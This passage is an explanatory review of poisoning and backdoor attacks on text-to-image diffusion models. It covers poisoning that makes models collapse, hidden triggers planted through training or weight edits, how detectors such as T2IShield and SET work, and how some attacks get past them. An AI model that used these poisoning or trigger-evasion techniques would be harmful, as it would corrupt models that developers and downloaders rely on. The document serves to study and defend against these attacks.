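Now replace the photograph in pair B with one of a cat and leave the caption as "dog". One pair in three is mismatched, so the average mismatch is 1/3. The comparisons between pairs become:

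| Pairs compared | Distance between images | Distance between captions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sum includes each comparison in both orders and each pair with itself, which makes nine entries. Four of them are 1, so

$$AD=0.8\times\frac{1}{3}+0.2\times\frac{4}{9}\approx0.267+0.089=0.356$$

The false pair causes two structural conflicts. Its image no longer resembles the other picture captioned "dog" and instead resembles the one captioned "cat".

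Real training sets never reach a difficulty of 0, because CLIP places even a good caption some distance from its image. The clean update set had a difficulty of 0.441.

The difficulty estimate needs adjusting for update training, because the model has already learned from a far larger set $T_0$. Pooling 50,000 new pairs with the old ones would hardly change the average difficulty, but the new pairs do change the model's weights. Ding and colleagues therefore estimate the difficulty as a weighted sum, $(1-\lambda)\,AD(T_0)+\lambda\,AD(T)$, where $T$ is the update set and $\lambda$ reflects how strongly it alters the model. They don't measure $\lambda$. In practice, they compare the difficulty of one update set with that of another.

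### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem is about the difficulty of the training set, not about pictures. Suppose that a set of $N$ pairs has $n$ pairs for each concept, and that an attacker replaces $m$ of these with false ones in each of $C_P$ concepts, always with a different destination. With distances of 0 and 1, as in the toy example, Ding and colleagues show that the difficulty is at least

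$$\frac{\alpha\,m\,C_P}{N}+\frac{4(1-\alpha)\,m\,(n-m)}{N^2}\,C_P$$

Both parts grow with $C_P$, so if clean concepts are well separated, some arrangement of the poison makes the difficulty rise with the number of poisoned concepts. However, concepts in real data overlap, and the theorem doesn't cover every arrangement.

The fraction $mC_P/N$ in the theorem is the share of false pairs in the training set. With 500 concepts of 100 pairs each, 40 of them false, the first part is 0.32 and the second is 0.0004. The proven rise therefore comes almost entirely from the larger number of false pairs rather than from connections among concepts.

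Ding and colleagues conjecture that a model can handle only a certain amount of difficulty, and that beyond this limit it collapses and produces averages. If poisoned data pairs "apple" with pictures of hats and "car" with pictures of apples, the word "apple" is linked to both apples and hats, and pictures of apples are linked to both "apple" and "car". With hundreds of such links, each word is entangled with many others, and a weighted average of all the images involved may not look like anything recognizable.

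Ding and colleagues' theory predicts that a model gets worse as more concepts are poisoned. It can't predict how many poisoned concepts will make a particular model collapse, because that limit depends on the model's architecture and embedding spaces, and difficulty values from different datasets can't be compared.

Another, rougher explanation is that all words share the same cross-attention matrices. When training shifts the value for one poisoned word, a word with a similarity of 0.1 to it shifts by a tenth as much. Suppose an attacker poisons 500 words, each towards a different object, so that the shifts point in unrelated directions. An unpoisoned word with a similarity of 0.1 to all of them then shifts by about $0.1\times\sqrt{500}\approx2.2$ times as much as a single poisoned word does from its own poison. This shift points towards no particular object, which fits with noisy maps.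 The estimate ignores the clean pairs that pull words back, and no experiment has tested it.

### How Ding and colleagues scored the pictures

Ding and colleagues prompted each model with "a photo of" followed by each of 1,000 common nouns, and generated five pictures per noun. Half of the nouns came from the pool they used for poisoning. The other half were unpoisoned, and 78 per cent of those had no synonym in the pool.

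A picture counted as accurate if its CLIP similarity to its noun was above 0.236, a threshold that 90 per cent of pictures from the unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed. It counted as usable if it was accurate and also had a predicted beauty score above 6.5. The second condition is necessary because some pictures pass the similarity test even though they are misaligned with the prompt or carry no information, as examples from Ding and colleagues show.

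In the first experiment, five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were each trained on a set in which 1 per cent of the pairs poisoned a single concept. Only 12 per cent of the pictures for the poisoned concept were accurate, but 92 per cent passed the beauty test, so the models were usually drawing the wrong object well. Accuracy for 500 other concepts was 83 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a model updated on clean pairs.

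This fits the theory. Poisoning 1 per cent of the pairs can raise the difficulty by at most roughly 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, and the measured rise was about 0.003. If a model breaks because the difficulty rises, poisoning one word should leave the rest almost intact.

### Results for many concepts

With hundreds of poisoned concepts, far fewer pictures were usable:

| Model and type of poison | None | 100 concepts | 250 concepts | 500 concepts |
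|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, mislabelled | 88% | 58% | 42% | 36% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, clean-label | 88% | 66% | 55% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, mislabelled | 89% | 18% | 17% | 12% |
| SDXL, mislabelled | 88% | 50% | 46% | 38% |
| Trained from scratch, mislabelled | 73% | 52% | 47% | 48% |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the damage was general from the start, and the poisoned words did no worse than the others. With 500 mislabelled concepts, accuracy was 37 per cent for poisoned nouns and 34 per cent for untouched ones. With 100 clean-label concepts, the poisoned nouns scored 81 per cent and the untouched ones 72 per cent. Forty pairs per noun were apparently too few to teach the model many consistent swaps, such as drawing a hat whenever it was asked for an apple.

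The collapse didn't depend on poisoning the most common words either. Ding and colleagues poisoned 500 nouns ranked between 1,501 and 2,000 by frequency, then tested the model on 500 unpoisoned nouns of intermediate frequency. About 39 per cent of the pictures were usable, compared with 38 per cent when they had poisoned the top 500. The difficulty of the two training sets was also almost the same, at 0.60 and 0.59.

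Part of the loss may come from training on generated pictures rather than from the wrong captions. Ding and colleagues made their mislabelled pairs with pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a large part of the training set was synthetic when they poisoned 500 concepts. The clean comparison model was trained on ordinary LAION pictures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the score would have fallen if the same number of generated pictures had carried correct captions.

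### Results that difficulty does not explain

Within each type of poison, higher difficulty went with fewer usable pictures, but this did not hold across types. The set with 500 clean-label concepts had a slightly lower difficulty than the set with 100 mislabelled concepts (0.465 against 0.470), yet 47 per cent of its pictures were usable, compared with 58 per cent for the mislabelled set.

A likely reason is that CLIP's embedding of a clean-label dog picture is still close to that of an ordinary dog picture, so the measured conflict with the caption is small. The denoising network, however, trains on the autoencoder's latent, which is close to that of a cat. A difficulty score based on those latents might rank clean-label poison more accurately.

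Stable Diffusion 2.1 is the most extreme case. Its training sets were as difficult as those for version 1.5, but poisoning 100 concepts cut the share of usable pictures from 89 to 18 per cent. Many pictures were a block of one colour. CLIP still classed 85 per cent of the model's pictures as accurate, while only 29 per cent passed the beauty test. The CLIP score alone would not have revealed most of the damage.

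Ding and colleagues suspect the autoencoder. Version 2.1 has the same encoder as 1.5, but its decoder was retrained on high-quality images and may fail on latents unlike those of any real picture. Running the same latents through the older decoder would test this, because the two versions share a latent space. If the pictures came out recognisable, the newer decoder would be the cause. If they didn't, the cause would more likely be the denoising network or the text encoder, which also differs between the versions.

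The authors group SDXL with 2.1 as models that break down faster than 1.5, but this seems true of SDXL only when fewer concepts are poisoned. With 100 poisoned concepts, 50 per cent of SDXL's pictures were usable, compared with 58 per cent of 1.5's. With 250 and 500, SDXL did slightly better than 1.5.

Training from scratch shows yet another pattern. Here the models had 150,000 pairs, three times as many as in update training. Usable pictures fell to 47 per cent with 250 poisoned concepts but then stayed level, at 48 per cent with 500, although the difficulty rose from 0.52 to 0.59. The model may have reached a floor, or the difference may be chance. Even without poison only 73 per cent of its pictures were usable, so it had less to lose than the pretrained models. (The paper gives 40 poisoned pairs per concept for these sets too, but their difficulty values match those of the smaller sets,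 which implies the same share of poison and therefore about 120 pairs per concept.)

### How much poison the experiments used

Ding and colleagues describe 40 poisoned pairs per concept as weak poisoning, which is accurate for a single word. But poisoning 500 concepts at that rate takes 20,000 pairs, or 40 per cent of the 50,000 in the update set, and poisoning 100 concepts takes 8 per cent. Both shares are far higher than in the attacks on one word.

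The earlier SDXL test by Shan and colleagues also used a great deal of poison, with 100 Nightshade images for each of 250 concepts, or 25,000 in all. The model became largely unable to produce meaningful pictures. The update set also contained clean pairs, 100,000 according to the paper's main text but 50,000 according to its appendix. If the poison was added to the clean pairs, it made up 20 per cent of the total by the first figure and 33 per cent by the second.

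Ding and colleagues tested SDXL with 250 concepts, using 10,000 mislabelled pairs that made up exactly 20 per cent of the set. After this, 46 per cent of the pictures remained usable. The two results are hard to compare closely because the studies used different kinds of poison, different scores and different numbers of pairs per concept. In both, SDXL suffered general damage when about a fifth of its update set was poison.

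In a web-scale set of 600 million pairs, 8 per cent is 48 million pairs and 40 per cent is 240 million. A model trained from scratch on a set that large might collapse at a lower share, but nobody has tested this. The realistic target is again a model being updated on a small set, and even then the attacker would have to supply thousands of pictures.

### Many words or simply many false pairs

In these experiments, the number of poisoned concepts and the share of false pairs rise together, so either could be the cause. The measured alignment difficulty doesn't help to separate them, because for mislabelled pairs it is nearly a count of the false pairs. In the mislabelled sets, the structure term fell slightly as more concepts were poisoned, from 0.149 to 0.144. All of the increase in difficulty came from the feature term, which rose by about 0.047 for every 10 per cent of false pairs.

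Experiments on smaller datasets suggest that the count alone isn't enough to make a model collapse. Ding and colleagues trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, using the class names as captions. When they poisoned eight of the classes, 32 per cent of all pairs were false, but the model still drew the two untouched classes correctly 87 per cent of the time. A model with few words to learn can evidently train on many false pairs without collapsing. But the damage to untouched classes was erratic. With only two classes poisoned, the model drew the others correctly 62 per cent of the time, down from 96.

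In one test, a model was updated on 5,000 image-caption pairs from 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy across the untouched classes fell from 74 to 57 per cent when 50 classes were poisoned, and to 19 per cent when all 100 were. The larger drop is unsurprising, because every pair in that update set was false.

Chen and colleagues trained models with up to 20 per cent of captions randomly swapped. The models did not collapse, although the swaps must have affected nearly every common word. Judging by the feature term, the 20 per cent level should be about as difficult as poisoning 250 concepts in Ding and colleagues' sets, which left only 42 per cent of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 usable.

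Chen and colleagues trained from scratch and used other measures, so the comparison isn't controlled. But the difference fits how errors add up in shared matrices. Random errors largely cancel, so 40 of them typically shift a word only about a sixth as far as 40 false pairs that all push towards one object, and the shift that reaches other words shrinks by the same factor. Implosion would then need many words, each with its own consistent false meaning.

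A direct test would train three models, each with 20,000 false pairs, spread over 10 words in the first, 100 in the second and 500 in the third, and compare the damage to words that weren't poisoned. If only the share of false pairs in the training data mattered, the damage should be equal in all three.

### Many changed concepts without a collapse

In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model can acquire hundreds of false associations and still work. They had eight simulated attackers change the same copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, with 50 to 500 concepts in total, and compared several methods, including Nightshade.

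Poisoning 50 concepts with Nightshade cut accuracy on ordinary prompts, as judged by CLIP, from 96 per cent to 81 per cent, and poisoning 500 cut it to 57 per cent. The damage was serious, but the model did not collapse into noise, because the attacks still produced their intended objects 91 per cent of the time at 500 concepts. In Ding and colleagues' imploded models, by contrast, the poisoned words mostly produced no recognisable object.

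FID, which scores realism, changed little as the model lost accuracy. It was 18.7 for the clean model, 22.1 with 50 poisoned concepts and 21.6 with 500. Ding and colleagues had rejected FID as a poor measure of visual quality, and they were right to reject it for this purpose, because a model can draw realistic pictures of the wrong things.

Wang and colleagues then built a backdoor attack designed to avoid implosion. With 500 changed concepts, it succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 93 per cent. Each false association took effect only when the prompt contained a rare trigger word, so the ordinary word could keep its usual meaning. The attackers also had full control over training, which someone who only posts pictures online doesn't have.

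So a model can learn many false associations without breaking. Whether it breaks seems to depend on whether they contradict the correct ones. In Ding and colleagues' sets, "apple" had to mean both apples and hats, with nothing in the caption to show which. A trigger word removes most of that conflict. The result also means a model that passes every quality test could still contain hundreds of backdoors.

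### Filtering and recovery

Ding and colleagues examined three defences against implosion from clean-label poison. An alignment filter strict enough to remove half of the poisoned pairs would also remove 21 per cent of the clean ones. In a set with 20,000 poisoned and 30,000 clean pairs, that would leave 10,000 poisoned and 23,700 clean, reducing the share of poison only from 40 to 30 per cent. The filter would probably not prevent implosion, since poisoning just 20 per cent of the pairs cut the share of usable pictures to 55 per cent.

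Filtering out pairs with a high training loss looks no more promising. Ding and colleagues estimated the loss here from how much each pair adds to the difficulty, rather than measuring it directly. The structure part of that estimate had almost the same distribution in clean and poisoned pairs, and the feature part is the same CLIP distance the alignment filter uses.

The third defence is to keep training the damaged model on clean pairs. They tried this on a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had imploded after the poisoning of 500 concepts:

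| Clean pairs in further training | Accurate pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| 5,000 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 20,000 | 72% |
| 30,000 | 73% |
| Model that was never poisoned | 90% |

The first 5,000 pairs recovered more than a quarter of the lost accuracy, but 30,000 recovered only half. Longer training with far more data might restore the rest, but the repair could then cost more than the original update.

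Ding and colleagues therefore advise developers to go back to the last model saved before the poisoning, as Shan and colleagues had suggested. This is simple for update training, because the older model still exists and the developer loses only what the update added. It doesn't help a developer who trained from scratch on poisoned data and has no clean version to return to.

Going back to an earlier saved model also requires knowing when the poison arrived. This is fairly easy with implosion, since a few hundred ordinary prompts would expose the damage before release. A single poisoned word might go unnoticed through several updates, so the last few saved models could all contain the poison.

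The scraped pictures are still poisoned after the developer restores the model, so training on them again would cause the same damage. Before the next update, the developer has to find the poisoned pairs or collect new pairs. Ding and colleagues made their clean-label images with Nightshade's public code. LightShed would miss about 4 of 20,000 such images at its reported detection rate.

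## Hidden trigger words and how attention reveals them

Testing with a few hundred ordinary prompts would expose an imploded model but not a well-made backdoor, because the prompts wouldn't contain its trigger. There are too many words and phrases to try them all, so most detection methods examine the model's cross-attention while it generates an image.

### Patches, objects and styles

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) planted three kinds of backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The patch backdoor put a small fixed picture in the upper left corner of the image, the object backdoor replaced one object with another, and the style backdoor changed the look of the whole image.

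The usual trigger was a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen but that the text encoder still reads. Someone could paste it in with a prompt copied from a website and never notice. To measure success, Zhai and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise each change:

| Backdoor | Change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Letter "M" | 98.8% |
| Patch | Landscape | 97.8% |
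| Patch | Line drawing of a face | 88.5% |
| Object | Motorbike to bicycle | 73.0% |
| Object | Dog to cat | 65.8% |
| Style | Black-and-white photo | 75.7% |
| Style | Oil painting | 64.9% |
| Style | Watercolour | 60.1% |

Patches were the easiest to learn, probably because a patch has the same pixels every time, whereas a cat has to fit into each new scene. On ordinary prompts, the backdoored models had FID scores between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the clean model. Their pictures were therefore about as realistic as the clean model's, although FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt.

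The object backdoor also worked for related words. With the trigger, "puppy" produced a kitten, although no training caption contained "puppy". This is consistent with all words sharing the same cross-attention matrices.

The trigger's attention map depended on the type of backdoor. For a patch backdoor, the map was bright over the patch. For an object backdoor, it was bright over the nose, whiskers and ears that distinguish a cat from a dog. For a style backdoor, it spread across the whole picture.

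### What the attacker had to control

Despite the words "data poisoning" in the title, Zhai and colleagues assume the attacker controls training. The attacker might be a cloud company that trains models for customers, or someone who publishes a backdoored model for others to download. A person who can only post captioned pictures could not have carried out most of their attacks.

The data would have been easy to get. For each object backdoor, Zhai and colleagues took 500 pairs from LAION, half for each object. To make the model generate cats in place of dogs, they kept the cat pictures, changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. Anyone could post such dirty-label pairs. The patch and style backdoors used general LAION pairs.

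But the training differed in two ways from what a company would do with scraped pairs. For objects and styles, the model learned to copy the predictions of a frozen, clean version of Stable Diffusion that received a different caption, instead of learning to predict the noise in the pictures. For example, when the backdoored model received "dog" with the trigger, the clean one received "cat". Another part of the loss kept the two models' predictions close together on ordinary captions.

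The attacker also decided how often the model trained on each pair. Training the object backdoors took 8,000 steps of 16 pairs each. Those 128,000 pairs amount to about 256 passes over a set of 500. In the first stage of Stable Diffusion's original training, by contrast, most of the available web pairs can't have appeared even once.

The patch backdoor comes closest to an attack an outsider could carry out, because the model learned the patch through the ordinary noise-prediction error. Zhai and colleagues also tried the attack without the clean model's help, using different shares of poisoned pairs. The model still learned the patch and reproduced it more accurately as the share rose, but always less accurately than with the clean model's help. Its ordinary pictures were also worse.

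Plain training also made some backdoors easier to discover. When the trigger was the phrase "I love diffusion", the patch appeared even when a prompt contained only some of those words. Zhai and colleagues fixed this by changing the captions in the part of the loss that protects ordinary prompts. This again required control over training.

These experiments show that Stable Diffusion can learn hidden triggers, but not how many poisoned pairs this would take in scraped training data. The number could be small, as Souly and colleagues found for rare triggers in language models. However, an attack that trained the model hundreds of times on the same 500 pairs is not enough to estimate it.

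The patch backdoor still worked after 10,000 steps of further training on ordinary pairs. It quickly disappeared when Zhai and colleagues put the trigger at the start of some ordinary captions, because this trained the model to produce ordinary pictures when the trigger was present. A developer could use this remedy only after finding the trigger.

### Tampering with a model that others download

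Some attackers skip the training pairs and change parts of a finished model:

- *Rickrolling the Artist*, a 2023 attack by Lukas Struppek and colleagues, retrains the text encoder. A prompt that contains a look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "о" in place of a Latin one, then gets almost the same embedding as a prompt the attacker has chosen.
- EvilEdit (2024) edits the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, so that a phrase such as "beautiful cat" produces the keys and values of "zebra". It needs no pictures and no training in the usual sense.
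- SemBD, from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, changes the same matrices but responds to a meaning instead of fixed words. The trigger might be any description of a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden.

All three need write access to the model's weights, which posting pictures online doesn't provide. Scraped pairs can't alter a text encoder that stays frozen during training. Training on the pairs does change the key and value matrices, but the person who posted them can't set those matrices to chosen values.

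The people at risk are those who download models from sharing platforms such as Hugging Face. They need to know who made the model file and whether anyone has changed it since, because filtering training pairs won't protect them.

A company that downloads a public model and updates it on scraped pictures faces both risks, because its own training may not remove an inherited backdoor. SemBD still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after further training on clean pictures. A detector that examines the model during generation could in principle catch either kind of backdoor, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

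### How a trigger changes other words' attention maps

In an ordinary picture, each word's attention map roughly follows the part of the scene it describes. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a backdoor trigger can make the other words' maps take on the shape of the trigger's map. They call this the assimilation phenomenon, and attribute it to the trigger having to suppress the rest of the prompt to force a fixed picture.

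Their simpler test measures how much the maps for one prompt differ from each other:

$$F=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\big\rVert_F$$

- $L$ is the number of tokens in the prompt.
- $M^{(i)}$ is the attention map of token $i$, averaged over all denoising steps.
- $\bar M$ is the average of all the maps.
- The double bars with the subscript $F$ mean the Frobenius norm, which squares every number in a grid, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

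In the earlier example with two regions, "dog" has the map (0.88, 0.12) and "grass" has (0.12, 0.88). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each number in the maps differs from 0.5 by 0.38, so $F=\sqrt{0.38^2+0.38^2}\approx0.54$. If a trigger makes both maps (0.5, 0.5), $F$ falls to 0. T2IShield flags a prompt when its $F$ is below a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set at 2.5 for the much larger maps in Stable Diffusion.

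Their other test uses the covariance of the maps, a more detailed record of how the maps vary together. It needs a classifier, which they trained on 3,000 ordinary prompts and 3,000 with triggers. They evaluated both tests on new prompts, half of them ordinary and half with different triggers and target pictures. The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that the test flags).

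| Attack | Frobenius norm | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| VillanDiffusion | 78.0% | 86.9% |
| Average | 86.5% | 88.9% |

VillanDiffusion places its backdoor in a small add-on to the denoising network. This backdoor is harder to detect because the other words' attention maps have the same shape as the trigger's map but still vary in brightness. Both attacks tamper with the model, so these results don't show how well T2IShield detects backdoors that come from poisoned pairs.

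### False alarms and removal

An F1 score overstates how useful a detector would be in practice when half the test prompts contain triggers. On VillanDiffusion, the covariance test had a precision of 80.2 per cent and a recall of 95 per cent. With equal numbers of ordinary and triggered prompts, this means it wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of the ordinary ones. If only one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, the test would raise more than 200 false alarms for each triggered prompt it caught.

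T2IShield's second stage searches a flagged prompt for the trigger and can rule out false alarms. It splits the prompt in half, generates a picture from each half and keeps a half whose picture resembles the one from the full prompt. It repeats this until one token remains. If neither half produces a similar picture, the prompt was probably harmless. This search identified triggers with an F1 score of 86.4 per cent.

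However, the search took about 39 seconds per prompt, compared with 14 seconds to generate a picture and at most a few hundredths of a second for the attention tests. If a service ran the search on 23 per cent of ordinary prompts, its average computing time per picture would rise by about two thirds.

Once the search has found a trigger, the defender can edit the model so that the trigger acts like an empty prompt. Wang and colleagues tried two existing editing methods, ReFACT and UCE, on 16 triggers. ReFACT lowered the average attack success rate from 97 to 1 per cent and mostly restored the pictures that users had asked for. UCE lowered it to 20 per cent, but the pictures matched users' requests hardly any better than before.

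### Testing one word at a time

A trigger that changes only one object doesn't need to suppress the rest of the prompt. When EvilEdit turns "beautiful cat" into a zebra, the zebra still walks among people if the prompt describes that, and the attention maps look ordinary. *Fine-grained Prompt Screening* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) presents a test for such backdoors.

The method pairs every word in a prompt with every object word and compares the keys and values of the pair with those of the object alone. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" produce similar keys and values, because a beautiful cat is still a cat. In a model where EvilEdit has made "beautiful cat" a trigger, the keys and values are very different.

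Some harmless words also change an object a great deal. A motorcycle store, for example, looks unlike most other stores. Xu and colleagues therefore use BERT, a separate language model, to measure how similar the two phrases ought to be, and subtract the result:

$$\text{score}=\text{similarity in cross-attention}-\text{similarity in BERT}$$

Suppose "beautiful cat" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.5 in the image generator but 0.9 in BERT. The score is −0.4, below the threshold of −0.29, so "beautiful" is suspicious. If "motorcycle store" and "store" have similarities of 0.5 and 0.6, the score is −0.1, which is above the threshold. These similarities are invented, but the threshold comes from 1,000 clean prompts. To reduce false alarms, the method counts a word's suspicious pairings before it flags the prompt, and gives double weight to neighbouring words.

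Xu and colleagues compared their test with T2IShield on four attacks. One of them, Personalization, plants triggers with the methods people use to teach a model a new object. The F1 scores were:

| Attack | T2IShield | Word-level test |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 87.7% | 96.7% |
| VillanDiffusion | 73.7% | 93.1% |
| Personalization | 20.4% | 88.4% |
| EvilEdit | 36.0% | 86.9% |
| Average | 54.4% | 91.3% |

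The word-level test also identifies the trigger without a separate search. For EvilEdit, it found the trigger with an F1 score of 83.6 per cent, while T2IShield's search scored 0. That search compares whole pictures, so it works poorly when most of the picture still depends on the other words.

The comparison covers only keys and values, so it could miss a backdoor elsewhere in the network. Zhai and colleagues' attack, for example, trained the whole denoising network, and Xu and colleagues didn't include it. Their method also looks for a single suspicious word, which may not exist if the trigger is a sentence's structure or overall meaning.

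### Disturbing attention to see how it reacts

In April 2026, Li and colleagues described a more active detector, SET, which multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax and then measures how much each layer's output changes. A factor of 0.2 makes the weights more equal, and a factor of 20 gives nearly all the weight to the highest score.

They explain the idea with a layer that has only two tokens. Let the tokens' scores be $a$ and $b$, their weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their values single numbers $v_1$ and $v_2$. The output $R$ then responds to a small change in $\lambda$ at this rate:

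$$\left.\frac{dR}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda=1}=p_1\,p_2\,(a-b)\,(v_1-v_2)$$

In the dog and grass example, the scores are 2 and 0 and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the values differ by 1, the rate is 0.88 × 0.12 × 2 ≈ 0.21. If a trigger scores 6 against 0, its weight is 0.998 and the rate falls to about 0.015, because the trigger already has nearly all the attention. A different backdoor might keep the scores at 2 and 0 but triple the difference between the values, which would raise the rate to 0.63.

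A backdoor can therefore make the output either less or more sensitive than normal. SET learns the normal range from 1,000 clean prompts and flags a prompt whose responses lie too far outside it in any direction.

Li and colleagues prove that ordinary and triggered prompts respond differently for factors close to 1 if their average sensitivities differ, but they assume this difference rather than derive it. SET uses factors from 0.2 to 20, mostly far from 1, so the evidence for the detector is mainly experimental.

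The table below gives SET's results and the better result from T2IShield's two tests. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random triggered prompt a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one, so guessing would get 50 per cent. Accuracy also depends on the threshold above which the detector flags a prompt.

| Attack | T2IShield AUROC | SET AUROC | SET accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
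| VillanDiffusion | 96.1% | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| Zhai and colleagues' attack | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 45.0% | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| IBA | 40.9% | 92.9% | 64.9% |

IBA, the attack from *Trigger without Trace* (2025), uses a sentence structure as its trigger, so the prompt need not contain any odd word or character. The attack also trains the model to keep its attention maps looking normal. As a result, T2IShield's covariance test had an AUROC of only 5.5 per cent, meaning it nearly always rated a triggered prompt as less suspicious than a clean one.

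SET ranks IBA's prompts well but classifies only 64.9 per cent of prompts correctly, so the boundary it learned from clean prompts must be in the wrong place. A defender with examples of the attack could move the boundary, but SET is meant for defenders without such examples.

Another detector, from *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), tracks how attention changes from one denoising step to the next. The better of its two versions had an average AUROC of 86 per cent over the same five attacks, compared with 95.1 per cent for SET.

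SET's lead depends heavily on its settings. When Li and colleagues used 800 clean prompts instead of 1,000, the AUROC fell from 95.1 to 61.8 per cent, and with 1,200 it fell to 44.5. Measuring the first three denoising steps instead of the first five lowered it to 42. Two of these three small changes made the detector worse than guessing. Someone checking a downloaded model has no triggered prompts to tune the settings with, and the settings that worked in these experiments might fail on another model.

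### Triggers based on meaning

SemBD is a harder test for detectors because many different sentences can activate the same backdoor. Chen and colleagues planted the backdoor with 11 descriptions of one scene, then tried 100 new descriptions written by GPT-5, all of which activated it. This works because sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings, and the edited matrices turn similar embeddings into similar keys and values.

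The attack also makes the model draw several related objects instead of one, which spreads attention over the picture. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a single target object to see how much this mattered. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector flagged:

| Detector | Clean model | SemBD | SemBD with one target object |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, Frobenius norm | 11.4% | 25.8% | 100% |
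| T2IShield, covariance | 5.4% | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| NaviT2I | 9.8% | 12.0% | 34.0% |
| UFID | 18.7% | 20.1% | 15.7% |

NaviT2I hides the prompt's words one at a time and measures how the network's activity changes. UFID adds random phrases and checks whether the picture stays the same. Only the Frobenius norm test detected the full version of SemBD at a rate clearly above its false alarm rate on a clean model.

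The last column shows that a trigger based on meaning doesn't by itself defeat T2IShield. Both of its tests caught nearly every triggered prompt when the target was one object, so the spread-out target is why they failed on the full attack. NaviT2I and UFID did poorly in both cases, which suggests that changing or hiding a few words isn't enough to detect the attack when the whole sentence is the trigger.

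A weakness of such a trigger is that ordinary users can activate it by accident, because a complete description of the scene is a normal prompt. Incomplete descriptions sometimes work too. In SDXL, 38 per cent of the prompts that left out the subject activated the backdoor. Across all incomplete prompts, the rate was 3 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6 per cent for SDXL. Testers who try many everyday scenes are therefore more likely to find this backdoor than one that needs an invisible character.

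Li and colleagues didn't test SET on SemBD, so it's unknown whether SET can detect that attack. SET measures the response to the whole prompt, so it doesn't depend on finding a suspicious word. But its accuracy was only about 65 per cent on each of two similar attacks: EvilEdit, which edits the same matrices as SemBD, and IBA, which also has no single trigger word. Xu and colleagues' word-level test hasn't been tried on SemBD either.

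Results for the same detector can also differ widely between studies. Chen and colleagues report that T2IShield's covariance test caught 7.4 per cent of triggered prompts from Zhai and colleagues' attack, while Li and colleagues report 97 per cent accuracy. The two groups may have tested different versions of the attack. Li and colleagues describe it as not tied to particular input text, which fits a version that adds a patch or changes the style better than one that swaps dogs for cats. A fair comparison would test every detector on the same backdoored models and prompts.

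### Damage to prompts without the trigger

A backdoor in the text encoder can also affect people who never use the trigger. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) used the method from *Rickrolling the Artist* to make a trigger produce black-and-white pictures. The altered model then often failed to produce black-and-white pictures when users asked for them in plain words. For instance, the prompt "A black and white photo of a cat" produced a cat in colour.

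They measured the damage by comparing each prompt's embedding before and after the attack:

$$\text{drift}(x)=1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $f$ is its embedding from each encoder, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two. The drift is 0 if the embedding still points in the same direction. None of the prompts contained the trigger. Some described the attacker's target, while the others used neutral words such as "photo". Drift was greater for the prompts about the target:

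| Attacker's target | Drift compared with neutral prompts |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times |
| Blurry style | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

For black-and-white prompts, CLIP's score for how well the picture matched the text fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third. Dog prompts showed no significant difference from neutral prompts. Chen and Zhu suggest that objects occupy compact areas of the embedding space, so the damage stays local, whereas a style can apply to almost any scene.

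The damage arises because the attacker's training has two aims. It pulls triggered prompts towards the target while trying to keep ordinary prompts where they were. The target phrase itself moves little, but the area around it has to stretch to make room for the triggered prompts. If $x_0$ is the target phrase and $\delta$ is a small change in wording, the shift in the embedding is roughly

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta f(x_0)+J\,\delta$$

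where $\Delta f$ is the difference between the two encoders' outputs and $J$ is a matrix that describes how quickly this difference grows as the wording changes. A small $\Delta f(x_0)$ can hide a large $J$, so "black and white photo" might stay almost in place while "grayscale image" moves a long way.

Earlier tests did not detect this because they averaged over general captions, few of which specify a black-and-white picture. On those captions, the match between text and picture fell only from about 0.30 to 0.28.

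Chen and Zhu argue that the encoder stays distorted after the trigger is removed. Editing the trigger to act like an empty prompt stops the attacker's picture, but a prompt such as "a black and white photo of a cat" still passes through the same encoder. They propose training the encoder to match a clean one on a wide range of prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 users have an easier option. Because the model uses OpenAI's public CLIP encoder unchanged, they can replace a suspicious copy with the original, although this wouldn't remove a backdoor in the denoising network.

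The method of attack also affects how much ordinary prompts change. When the attacker trained only the encoder's embedding for a new placeholder word, most ordinary prompts changed very little.

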